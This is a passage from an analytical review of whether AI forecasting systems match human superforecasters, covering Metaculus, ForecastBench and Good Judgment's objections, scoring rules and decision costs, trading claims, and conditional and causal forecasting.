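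Showing that two teams are about equal takes a different test. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions. A gap of 5 points means that one team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 5% lower. If the limit were 5 points, the spring result would just pass, because its interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4, but it would fail if the limit were 3.

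The summer result would fail with either limit, so it is weaker evidence of equality than the spring result, even though its score is closer to zero. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about 1 point with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the bots could be anywhere from slightly better to about 4 points worse. Narrowing that range much would take many more seasons, as the earlier sample-size calculation showed.

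### How individual Pros ranked

The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, although the ninth barely beat the best bot, GreeneiBot2, with an average Peer score of 20.6 to 20.5. Wilson reports that in the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

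Most of the Pros beat every bot in spring, yet the two teams were almost level, probably because the bots gained more from being combined. Bot makers build their systems separately, so some of the bots' errors cancel out. The Pros can read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's final forecast already includes some of what the other nine know, and combining the ten adds less.

The individual ranking may favor the Pros, because each had nine expert colleagues while each bot worked alone. The ranking also uses total scores, which penalize bots for missing questions. Preseen-Chestnut's average score would have put it fifth in spring, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because luck is more likely to misplace someone when many individuals are ranked.

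### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest between people and AI systems. In spring 2026, people took the first two places, ahead of a system from the forecasting company Preseen. AI systems took the first two places in the summer Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

Mantic, a London company, built the winning system. Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company with Ben Day in 2024. The system splits a question into smaller tasks, runs several research agents at once and combines their findings into one probability. It uses other companies' models, including GPT-6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Mantic has trained some of its models further on forecasting tasks. These details come from Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов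 на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent on a Russian-language news site.

According to the article, only some of the 676 participants were professional forecasters, so the claim in its headline that Mantic beat 676 superforecasters is wrong. Metaculus publishes new questions each week of the season for "forecasters new and experienced", and the fall 2026 edition has a prize pool of $5,000.

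Many entrants to open forecasting contests answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, Metaculus's simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, below the middle of that group. Everyone who beat it was in this smaller group, and most of the people it beat had answered few questions. The number of people an AI system beats in an open contest is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with the best forecasters.

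The order at the top can also change quickly. On August 20, a bot called laertes was first, two people were second and third, and the bots of Cassi AI and Mantic were fourth and fifth, according to de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Mantic's bot then rose to first before the end. The contest had about 60 questions, so the last few to resolve could easily have decided the winner. In spring, Mantic's bot had come only 19th in the individual ranking of Pros and bots, although the company may have improved it since.

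De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. The Pro comparison is stricter because Metaculus chooses both teams without looking at their results on the shared questions. The people and bots at the top of the Cup are there partly because they were lucky that season.

Luck alone can't explain the AI systems' success, though. With 676 people in the contest, there were many chances for a lucky person to finish first, but AI systems still took the top two places. They also held five of the top ten places in August. These results are good evidence that the leading systems forecast much better than a typical entrant and belong in the strongest group, but weaker evidence that they are better than the strongest people. In Metaculus's bot tournament over roughly the same months, four Pros did better than every bot.

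An open contest among volunteers also rewards persistence, which favors AI. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic-language documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels. De Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week, and a volunteer with a job is unlikely to spend a week on one of sixty questions.

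### ForecastBench's parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system ranked highest among them, followed by systems from Elon Musk's xAI and Google DeepMind. Superforecasters were still narrowly first. Harford later gave their score on the Brier Index as 68.9%, compared with 68.8% for the best AI system. The public scored 62.8%, and ordinary language models without special tuning, the kind most people use, scored a little over 61%.

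The institute tested whether chance could explain why each system scored worse than the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would finish at least this far behind them about 14% of the time. Because that is above the usual 5% limit, the institute calls the system statistically indistinguishable from them. The evidence still leans toward the superforecasters being better, though much less so for Cassi's system.

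The results differ between the two types of question. On dataset questions, AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only those questions. The top three came from Torchcast, a company that combines its own models with commercial ones.

On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters. The institute called this the first time any AI system had done so. It considers market questions the better test in some ways because they often require judgment about unusual events. Dataset questions suit a system that can quickly look up many figures. In April, the superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by about 0.02 on the Brier scale, but by August Cassi's system was ahead of them by about 0.005.

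That lead is tiny given that only 57 of the superforecasters' market forecasts had resolved, and neither side was significantly better than the market price after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi's system also ranked below the superforecasters overall in July. Since the two types of question count equally, it must have been behind on dataset questions, where other AI systems were ahead.

The institute cautioned that its comparison with the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that the results may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

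The comparison is also uneven because developers keep entering new systems, while the superforecasters had one attempt. A participant in a survey the institute published in February 2026 warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This risk is greatest when only the top entry is cited. Chance is a less convincing explanation when systems from three companies all come close, although related models answering similar questions can benefit from the same chance outcomes.

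### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment answered within weeks. Its main objection is that the superforecasters' results all come from July 2024, while developers have kept improving their AI systems. The difficulty adjustment can only estimate how the same people would do on the 2026 questions.

Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 study did not test superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone, with many questions and little time. The Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently forecast better than individuals. In an earlier post, Good Judgment estimated that about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question. Its clients typically get at least 16, who discuss the question, challenge one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

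Part of this objection is weaker than it looks because ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which already has some of the benefit of combining several people's forecasts. Neither the superforecasters nor the AI systems can revise a forecast after the deadline. But the study still leaves out the discussion and updating that Good Judgment considers essential, and it can't show how a well-organized team would compare.

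Metaculus's comparison partly fills that gap. Its Pros work as a team and answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, so the comparison doesn't require adjusting an old human score. In July, Good Judgment cited it in its own favor and correctly noted that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every season then available. On September 2, Wilson published the spring result, in which the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. The best recent evidence from a fresh human team therefore supports the institute's conclusion that the gap between humans and AI is small. But Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and they answer only short-range questions.

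The choice of questions is also disputed. Good Judgment, which takes its questions from people who have decisions to make, complains that many of ForecastBench's market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, or whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. If so, the AI lead on market questions is less significant than the institute suggests. Developers also now know which data series the dataset questions use and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters faced them only once.

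Good Judgment says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It has published no scores from that work that outsiders could use to check the claim.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would lose business if clients believed that a cheap AI system was as good. Several leading AI entrants have the opposite interest. Preseen and Mantic sell AI forecasts, and Mantic announced $25 million in investment on September 18, soon after the Cup. Lightning Rod, another company that builds forecasting models, promotes its work with ForecastBench results under the title *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. These commercial interests are a good reason to give the organizers' published scores more weight than either side's account of its private work.

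New human forecasts would make the dispute much easier to settle, because they would remove most of the uncertainty that comes from comparing forecasts made two years apart. In July, the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in the fall that it was gathering more human forecasts. On November 19, Alexander was still citing the July result as the evidence from ForecastBench. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaws if the superforecasters again work alone and cannot update their forecasts. It would prefer a continuing public competition with questions from real decision-makers.

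### When people expected parity

Bastani and colleagues made the earliest of these forecasts in October 2025 by extending the linear trend in ForecastBench scores. They estimated that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's announcement came within that interval, four months before the central date.

Most people who relied on judgment expected AI to take longer to catch up with superforecasters. In its February 2026 survey, the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts such as AI scientists and economists, and 2033 among the public. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally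 hard for AI" because it would require excellent calibration and restraint on many strange types of question. Five months after the survey, the best system's score was statistically level with the superforecasters' score.

All three dates now look late, but they could still technically be right, because the survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters and the best system in Harford's figures was still 0.1 points short. Good Judgment notes that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates did so because of the benchmark's design, including its old human scores and its many questions about weather, sports and finance, so they were not necessarily impressed by AI.

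Some forecasters have since changed their minds. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and suspected they were the wrong tool for the job. In August 2026, he thought they were close. He now considers hard-to-explain judgment less important to forecasting than he used to, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis.

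Most of the systems that have reached this level are specialized. Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind, and predicted that they would match the top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

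## Whether accurate forecasts are evidence of good judgment

On March 2, 2026, two days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas because of nearby attacks. Suppose a power company in Asia relied on that gas. Its managers would have had to notice, among all the other news, that their supply was in danger, and think of options, such as buying American gas, burning more coal or asking factories to use less power. Then they would have had to predict the results of each option, decide how much a blackout mattered compared with a higher fuel bill, and act before rival buyers pushed up the price.

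Strategic judgment is the ability to do all five of these things well. A forecasting tournament scores only part of one of them, prediction. The organizers choose the question and set the deadline, nobody has to suggest an option, and the forecaster doesn't bear the consequences of the outcome. Most of the questions are also about what will happen, whereas the managers needed to know what would happen under each option.

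### The case for forecasts as a stand-in

Forecasting well still requires much of the work that goes into a good decision. Astral Codex Ten describes asking a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the goal of a new philanthropic project. Five minutes later, the system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its explanation covered the biology (over 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed), the time needed for trials and approval, and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray every day to prevent a mild illness. It also included the problem that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so a real success might be impossible to confirm. A donor deciding whether to support the project would need much the same analysis. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave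 5–10%, although all three could be wrong.

Forecasters in a tournament do not choose their subjects. In a single season, a bot may have to forecast gasoline prices, aircraft deliveries and a Pentagon decision. For each, it has to find evidence, work out how often similar events have happened and, where the rules allow, revise its forecast as news arrives.

Tao and colleagues measured how well a model revises its forecasts. When Gemini 3.8 Flash kept notes, its probability changed by an average of 4.5 percentage points every two days, and 59% of the changes were in the same direction as the market's. Without notes or any other memory of its earlier forecasts, the average change was 8.4 points, and only half the changes matched the market's direction. A manager following the second set of forecasts would have kept changing plans for little reason. But the final Brier score without notes was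 only about 0.01 worse, so it barely reflected a fault that would matter a lot in practice.

Tetlock and Mellers's group found that the more accurate human volunteers in the Good Judgment Project tended to do better on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. They were also more open-minded (more willing to look for evidence against their own views) and updated their forecasts more often. According to Harford, Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization.

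Forecasting may therefore improve people's judgment as well as measure it. Harford points out that a person who gets a probability from an AI system misses this benefit, much like a student who has a language model write an essay.

These findings are weaker evidence about AI because traits that go together in people may not go together in a model. A volunteer who reads Ethiopian election documents to answer one question is probably curious and careful about other things too, whereas a bot may read them because its scaffold tells it to search official sources.

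### What the links with general capability show

Among AI models, too, the better forecasters tend to be better at other tasks. In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was −0.68, negative because lower Brier scores are better. The correlation with the computing power used in training was about the same, −0.67, but only just statistically significant. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, published in June 2026, reports a similar figure for 23 newer models. Their ForecastBench results had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks.

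These correlations are good evidence that ForecastBench measures something real. But they don't show that forecasting uses the same skill as the other tasks, because models trained with more data and computing power get better at almost everything. Similarly, children's vocabulary and shoe size are correlated because both increase with age.

If two abilities are linked only through general capability, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it. Suppose forecasting correlates at 0.68 with general capability, and a test of business decisions correlates at 0.80. The two would then correlate with each other at 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.54, even if, among equally capable models, the better forecasters were no better at business decisions.

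A partial correlation removes the effect of general capability:

(r_fb − r_fc × r_bc) / √((1 − r_fc²)(1 − r_bc²))

Here r_fb is the correlation between forecasting and business decisions, and r_fc and r_bc are their correlations with capability. The partial correlation is zero when r_fb is 0.54. If r_fb were 0.70, it would be about 0.35, which would suggest that the two abilities share something besides capability.

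Nobody seems to have made this calculation for a test of decisions, but Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) made it for two kinds of forecasting in the November version of *ForecastBench-Sim*. They had 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds, including a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch index. They also compared the scores with three leaderboards for real events:

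| Leaderboard | Correlation | With general capability removed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The confidence intervals for all three figures in the last column include zero. There may be a separate forecasting skill that carries over from simulated worlds to the real one, but these results don't establish it. If it is this hard to show that two kinds of forecasting share a skill, it will be even harder to show that forecasting and strategic judgment do.

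*CivWorldBench* (2026), another test of predictions about game worlds, reports rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 with real forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison included only four or five models. With four models, a rank correlation of 0.80 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models. Two random rankings would match at least that well one time in six.

Whether more capable models score better can depend on the scoring rule. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on the strategy game and found that, on the longest-range questions, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45) but did worse on numeric questions scored with the CRPS (−0.42). The same happened with real figures that grow faster and faster and then turn, such as Covid cases and house prices before the 2008 crash.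 The more capable models were better at spotting the growth and extended it further.

One of the series was Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. The model identified the right possibility but gave it almost no weight, which is a failure of judgment rather than knowledge.

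But the reversal may not be general. When Lee and colleagues replayed each strategy game 1,000 times and scored forecasts against the whole range of results, more capable models did better on numeric questions at every forecast horizon.

A tournament rank is also weaker evidence of wider ability for a system built specially for forecasting than for a general model. A general model usually improves at many things at once, but a company that trains a model further on forecasting questions, as Mantic has done, may improve only its forecasts.

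Better judgment may also improve a score only up to a point. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, one forecaster could understand events much better than another but score nearly the same.

### Whether correct forecasts come from sound reasoning

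A forecaster can be right for bad reasons, so Chi and colleagues scored evidence and reasoning separately in WorldReasoner, their backtest. For each question, an AI system reviewed the news after the outcome and diagrammed the events that led to it. Chi and colleagues then checked how many of a forecasting model's sources were among the articles behind this diagram. In some runs, the model also had to draw its own diagram of causes before forecasting, and they counted how many of the five most important events its diagram included.

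Search raised the models' average accuracy from 59% to 69%. Models that searched and drew a diagram of the causes found 9.8% of the important events, twice as many as those that drew one without searching. But their accuracy was 64%, lower than with search alone, so working out the causes did not help them choose the right answer.

Right and wrong forecasts often had equally good support:

| Measure | Right forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
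|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources, with search only | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Relevant sources, with search and diagram | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Important events found, with diagram only | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Important events found, with search and diagram | 10.8% | 8.0% |

One correct forecast is therefore very weak evidence of good reasoning. But Chi and colleagues' measure of reasoning is rough. When people checked 492 of the events in the AI-drawn diagrams, they accepted only 68% and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the claim. The model's version of an event also had to match the recorded wording and fall within a week of the recorded date, which partly explains the low percentages.

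In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) instead read the explanations that models gave during the first week of the war with Iran. They gave five models the news available at each of 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and asked them 42 questions about what would follow.

Some of the answers read like the work of a good analyst. On February 27, the day before the strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American military buildup had become "a trap of Trump's own making", because withdrawing without major concessions would look weak. GPT-5.4 answered that the buildup was more likely meant to gain leverage in the talks in Geneva. When Iran fired missiles toward British bases on Cyprus, both models explained that NATO as a whole was unlikely to join the war, since it acts by consensus and Iran had not directly attacked a member.

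Li and colleagues scored each answer by how close its probability was to the outcome, with 1 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects but 0.67 on the spread of the war and on political signals. This suggests they were better at following the consequences of a gas shortage than at reading leaders' intentions. But there were only nine economic questions, and some were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The scoring rule also rewards exaggerated probabilities, so small differences between the models mean little.

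Forecast scores are a useful check on a model's explanations. After Israel sent ground forces into Lebanon on March 3, Claude gave a sensible account of how defense pacts could draw reluctant countries into the war. But it scored 0.35 on the three questions asked at that point, which were about further expansion, ground operations by several countries and Iran's support for the militia Hezbollah. Answering 50% to all three would have scored better. A reader who judged Claude by its explanation alone would have trusted it too much, though three questions are too few to show that it is a bad forecaster.

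Neither study tests whether a model would have noticed the right question by itself. Li and colleagues chose the moments and questions partly by interviewing five people in the Middle East about the events they remembered most vividly and what they wondered about during the war.

### When the better score gives the worse decision

Good forecasts can lead to bad decisions because a Brier score doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a company faces ten risks, one of which will strike. Protection costs 1 per risk, and an unprotected loss costs 20. The company should protect itself against any risk with a probability above 5%, because the expected loss is then more than 1.

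One forecaster gives every risk 4% and another gives every risk 20%:

| | Says 4% | Says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| Risks protected against | none | all ten |
| Total cost | 20 | 10 |

The first forecaster has the better score because 4% is closer than 20% to the true rate of 10%. But 4% is below the company's 5% threshold and the true rate is above it, so following the first forecaster's advice costs twice as much as following the second's. The log score also puts the first forecaster slightly ahead, at −0.359 to −0.362. The Brier gap of 0.006 is similar in size to Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions in August, which was about 0.005.

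If protection cost 3 per risk instead of 1, the threshold would be 15%. Protecting against all the risks would cost 30 and protecting against none would cost 20, so the first forecaster would give the better advice.

The Brier score weights all such thresholds equally. To see why, call the threshold t and measure costs as a share of the loss, so protection costs t and an unprotected loss costs 1. Compared with someone who knows the outcome, a person who protects needlessly wastes t, and one who fails to protect when the event happens loses an extra 1 − t.

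Now imagine many decision-makers who all use the forecast f, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the people with thresholds above f have failed to protect themselves, and the average extra loss is

∫ (1 − t) dt from f to 1 = (1 − f)² / 2

If it doesn't happen, the people with thresholds below f have protected themselves for nothing, and the average waste is

∫ t dt from 0 to f = f² / 2

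Either way, the average cost of the error is exactly half the Brier score.

In the example, the two forecasts lead to different decisions only for people with thresholds between 4% and 20%. One in ten of the risks occurs, so the 20% forecast is better for people with thresholds from 4% to 10%, and the 4% forecast is better for those with thresholds from 10% to 20%. The second range is wider, so the 4% forecast gets the better Brier score.

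An average over all thresholds suits someone who faces many kinds of decisions, or an organizer who doesn't know who will use the forecasts. It is a poor fit for a flood agency or a hospital preparing for an epidemic, because their precautions usually cost little compared with the disaster. They need forecasts that are accurate at low probabilities, and the difference between 60% and 70% hardly matters to them. The log score suits them better because it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, but as the example shows, it can still give the better score to the forecaster who is less useful to a particular user.

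This conflict arises only between imperfect forecasters. Someone who said 10% for every risk would have had the best Brier score of the three, 0.090, and would also have told the company to protect itself. When one forecaster is much more accurate than another, that forecaster will usually also give better advice at most thresholds. When scores are as close as those of the leading AI systems and the superforecasters, a user would do better to calculate from the published forecasts what each forecaster's advice would have cost at the user's own threshold.

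### Trading as a test of acting on forecasts

Trading tests more of strategic judgment than a tournament does. A trader has to find a wrong price, decide how much to stake, and act before others correct the price. But the outcomes are easier to weigh than in most decisions because they are all in dollars, and the trader rarely has to come up with a new course of action.

Tao and colleagues' models did badly at betting. Automatic bets based on differences between their forecasts and the market prices lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar staked when sold two days later. The researchers also let Gemini 3.8 Flash make its own trades. Every two days they showed it the prices and its position, and it could buy, hold or sell, with a limit of $1 each time. Over 177 trades it lost about 5 cents per dollar, which could easily be chance. The rules were slightly generous because they allowed fractions of a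 contract and did not round up the fees.

A trader makes money only by being right where the market is wrong, and these models were less accurate than the market. Their forecasts could still be useful to someone who had no market price to consult.

Some companies report far better results. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of Preseen used an AI system to turn $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises. The blog's author believes both claims, but the figures come from the companies themselves, and both sell AI forecasts.

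Luck alone is a poor explanation for the Kalshi result. At fair odds, any betting strategy has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If a hundred companies had tried, the chance of at least one succeeding by luck would have been less than 0.2%. This calculation assumes that the founder added no money later and did not start many accounts and report only the best. The result would also be less impressive if tens of thousands of individual traders had tried the same thing, because one of them might well have succeeded by luck, and the conference audience would have heard from that trader and not the others.

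FutureSearch's result would be much easier to get by luck. Many funds have a good year, and those that lose money rarely advertise it. The company says it has also beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, which makes luck less likely if it counted all its bets.

The companies' results and the simulation could both be right. Tao and colleagues let a general-purpose model trade every two days on a fixed set of questions, whereas a company can have its system search thousands of markets, skip those where it has no advantage, and bet within minutes of a news report. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that the system could not multiply its money as much again, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Much of the profit therefore probably came from finding small mistakes in neglected markets before anyone else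 did. Noticing those mistakes and acting in time takes skill, but a much narrower skill than recognizing that a power company is about to lose its gas supply.

There is some outside evidence for Preseen's skill in finance. Its bot won Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions, ahead of all the human entrants. But a single good result is not enough to establish skill, since a Preseen bot that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup was around 40th partway through the summer one. A company could make a much stronger case by naming a trading account in advance and letting an outside auditor publish every trade.

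## Long-range, conditional and rare-event questions that tournaments seldom score

Even an audited trading account would cover only questions that somebody had listed on a market. A power company choosing a gas supplier for the next fifteen years has other questions, such as how likely a shortage is if it signs with one supplier rather than another, how much gas its customers will want in 2040, and what the chance is of a war that closes the shipping route. Tournaments rarely ask such questions, and when they do, the outcomes come too late or too seldom to show who forecasts them well.

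### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election and 8% if they lose. If the Democrats win, the organizer can score the 12% but has to discard the 8%. An investor mostly wants to know the four-percentage-point difference, which the organizer can't score because only one of the two election results will happen.

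Scoring a forecast only when its condition comes true is fair. A proper scoring rule stays proper, because the stated probability doesn't affect the score when the condition fails. But if the conditions have a 20% chance on average, about four in five forecasts never get a score. With scores as variable as in spring 2026, confirming a lead of 2.5 points per question takes about 410 ordinary questions, so it would take about 2,050 conditional ones.

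Organizers can get a score every time by asking about both events together. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes pilot markets in which meteorologists and climate scientists bet on pairs of outcomes, and proposes longer-range markets on greenhouse gas concentrations and global temperature. If traders give high emissions a 30% chance, and high emissions with severe warming 21%, the implied chance of severe warming given high emissions is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. Every such bet eventually settles. But the log score of the combination that happens is

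ln P(X and Y) = ln P(X) + ln P(Y given X)

so it tests the conditional forecast only for the emissions that actually occur. If emissions turn out low, nobody learns whether the 70% was any good.

Ordinary prediction markets have to refund every bet on a conditional question when the condition fails, and Alexander adds that such questions attract fewer customers than sports. An AI system can answer them immediately, and several companies sell this as a feature. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent. For example, if the Democrats have an even chance of winning and the forecasts of a crash in the two branches are 12% and 8%, the overall probability of a crash must be 10%. This prevents contradictions but doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since 30% and 20% would be just as coherent with an overall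 25%.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. According to Alexander, who spoke to people there, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what such questions meant. Alexander gives no figures. The experts expected gradual rather than sudden improvement. They would not guess whether today's systems are better or worse than an average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. A new benchmark should provide a better measure in a few months.

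The evidence is thin and out of date. Metaculus's bots went from 20 points behind the Pros to about one point behind in less than a year, so a weakness found in late 2025 may be much smaller now.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A conditional forecast can't show what effect an election would have on the economy, which is usually what people want to know when they ask about the two together. In Alexander's example, a Republican president imposes tariffs and starts a war, prices rise, and unhappy voters elect the Democrats. The economy stays bad into the next year, so a Democratic win is a sign of a bad economy without being the cause of it.

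Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election, and the winner has no effect on it at all:

| | Weak economy before the election | Strong economy before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Democrats win | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of a recession the next year, whoever wins | 60% | 20% |

Three-quarters of Democratic wins happen in a weak economy, so the chance of a recession given a Democratic win is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Given a Republican win, it is 30%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter would be mistaken to take any of the 20-point gap as the effect of voting Democratic.

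To get the causal answer, a forecaster has to compare the parties within each kind of economy, then weight the results by how common each kind is:

P(Y if someone imposes X) = Σ P(Y given X and z) × P(z)

Here z is the state of the economy before the election. The calculation gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for either winner, so the election result has no effect.

The experts Alexander spoke to suggested building causal forecasts this way, by adding background conditions such as the earlier state of the economy or a war. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far more than a person could forecast, but an AI system could do so at only somewhat greater cost. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

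Even with more combinations, the forecaster may get the wrong answer by leaving out a condition that matters or including one that the election itself changes. If the Democrats would abolish the tariffs and this would help the economy, comparing only cases with the same tariffs hides part of the effect of their winning. No real-world outcome can reveal either mistake, because nobody can rerun the election with a different winner.

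### Rerunning a game with one change

The institute's solution is Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up rival nations. Researchers can save a game, ask an AI system what will happen, and play on from the same point many times. The share of replays in which an event happens is its actual probability, which can't be observed for real events. Researchers can also change a single thing in the saved game and see how the results differ.

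Suppose players tend to build city walls when an enemy is near. In ordinary replays, an enemy might attack half of the walled cities and 30% of the others. But if the researchers add walls to a city, attacks on it might become less common. An AI system that understood the difference would predict a higher chance of attack on learning that players had built walls around a city, and a lower chance if the researchers added them.

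Detecting small effects takes many replays. If an event happens in 40% of 1,000 unchanged games and 45% of 1,000 altered ones, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about four points. With 10,000 of each, it is about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues have already replayed a simulated strategy game 1,000 times to score forecasts, so replay counts like these are realistic.

Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the drop in performance from ordinary to conditional to causal questions could be similar in both. That is plausible but untested. A saved game contains everything that can affect what happens next, whereas someone forecasting a recession has to work out which conditions matter and may never have heard of some of them. A system that confuses conditional and causal questions in Freeciv will probably do so in economics too, but even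 one that distinguishes them in Freeciv could fail in economics by overlooking an important cause.

### Questions that outlast the model

Some of the forecasts that AI systems made on ForecastBench in 2024 cannot be scored until 2034. Hardly anyone will be using those systems by then, so the scores will come too late to help people choose a forecaster. Good Judgment pointed out in early 2026 that the questions resolved so far tended to have short deadlines and plentiful data, while the longer-range questions that need more judgment were still open.

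Many old human forecasts are too vague to score, which limits their use as a way to avoid waiting for new long-range forecasts to resolve. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, quotes one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Scoring it requires deciding how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another, from 1983, was that large corporate farms run for absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, but it did not define "large" or "significant".

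A more promising substitute is to check the early steps of a long forecast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's early predictions with events and found that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become about 32, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

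This check came years before the main prediction could resolve, but its result depends heavily on how the indicators are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged by category, and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. The higher figure would bring the end of the takeoff forward by about a year, to mid-2028. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen from 65% to 75%. The method also assumes that later steps will keep the pace of earlier ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect this, because they think slower growth in computing power and staff should slow progress, while AI's own contribution to research should speed it up.

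Another substitute is to score a forecast by its agreement with other forecasts. One way is to score it against a later market price, which can be useful for a ten-year question if the price in year eight reflects much more information. Surrogate scoring needs no later price because it estimates each participant's accuracy from the other participants' predictions. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, researchers used it to reward people for predicting whether studies would replicate. They paid the four participants with the highest estimated accuracy in each batch of ten claims between $20 and $80, without waiting for any replication. Both methods can give a bad score to someone who is right when the group is wrong.

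Comparing forecasts can still show where forecasters disagree. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of experts and Metaculus's users, and corrects the experts' figures for their known pessimism. But Mantic made its forecasts on June 16 and the Metaculus figures are from August 11, so any difference between them may only reflect news from the eight weeks in between.

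### What a million crowd forecasts show

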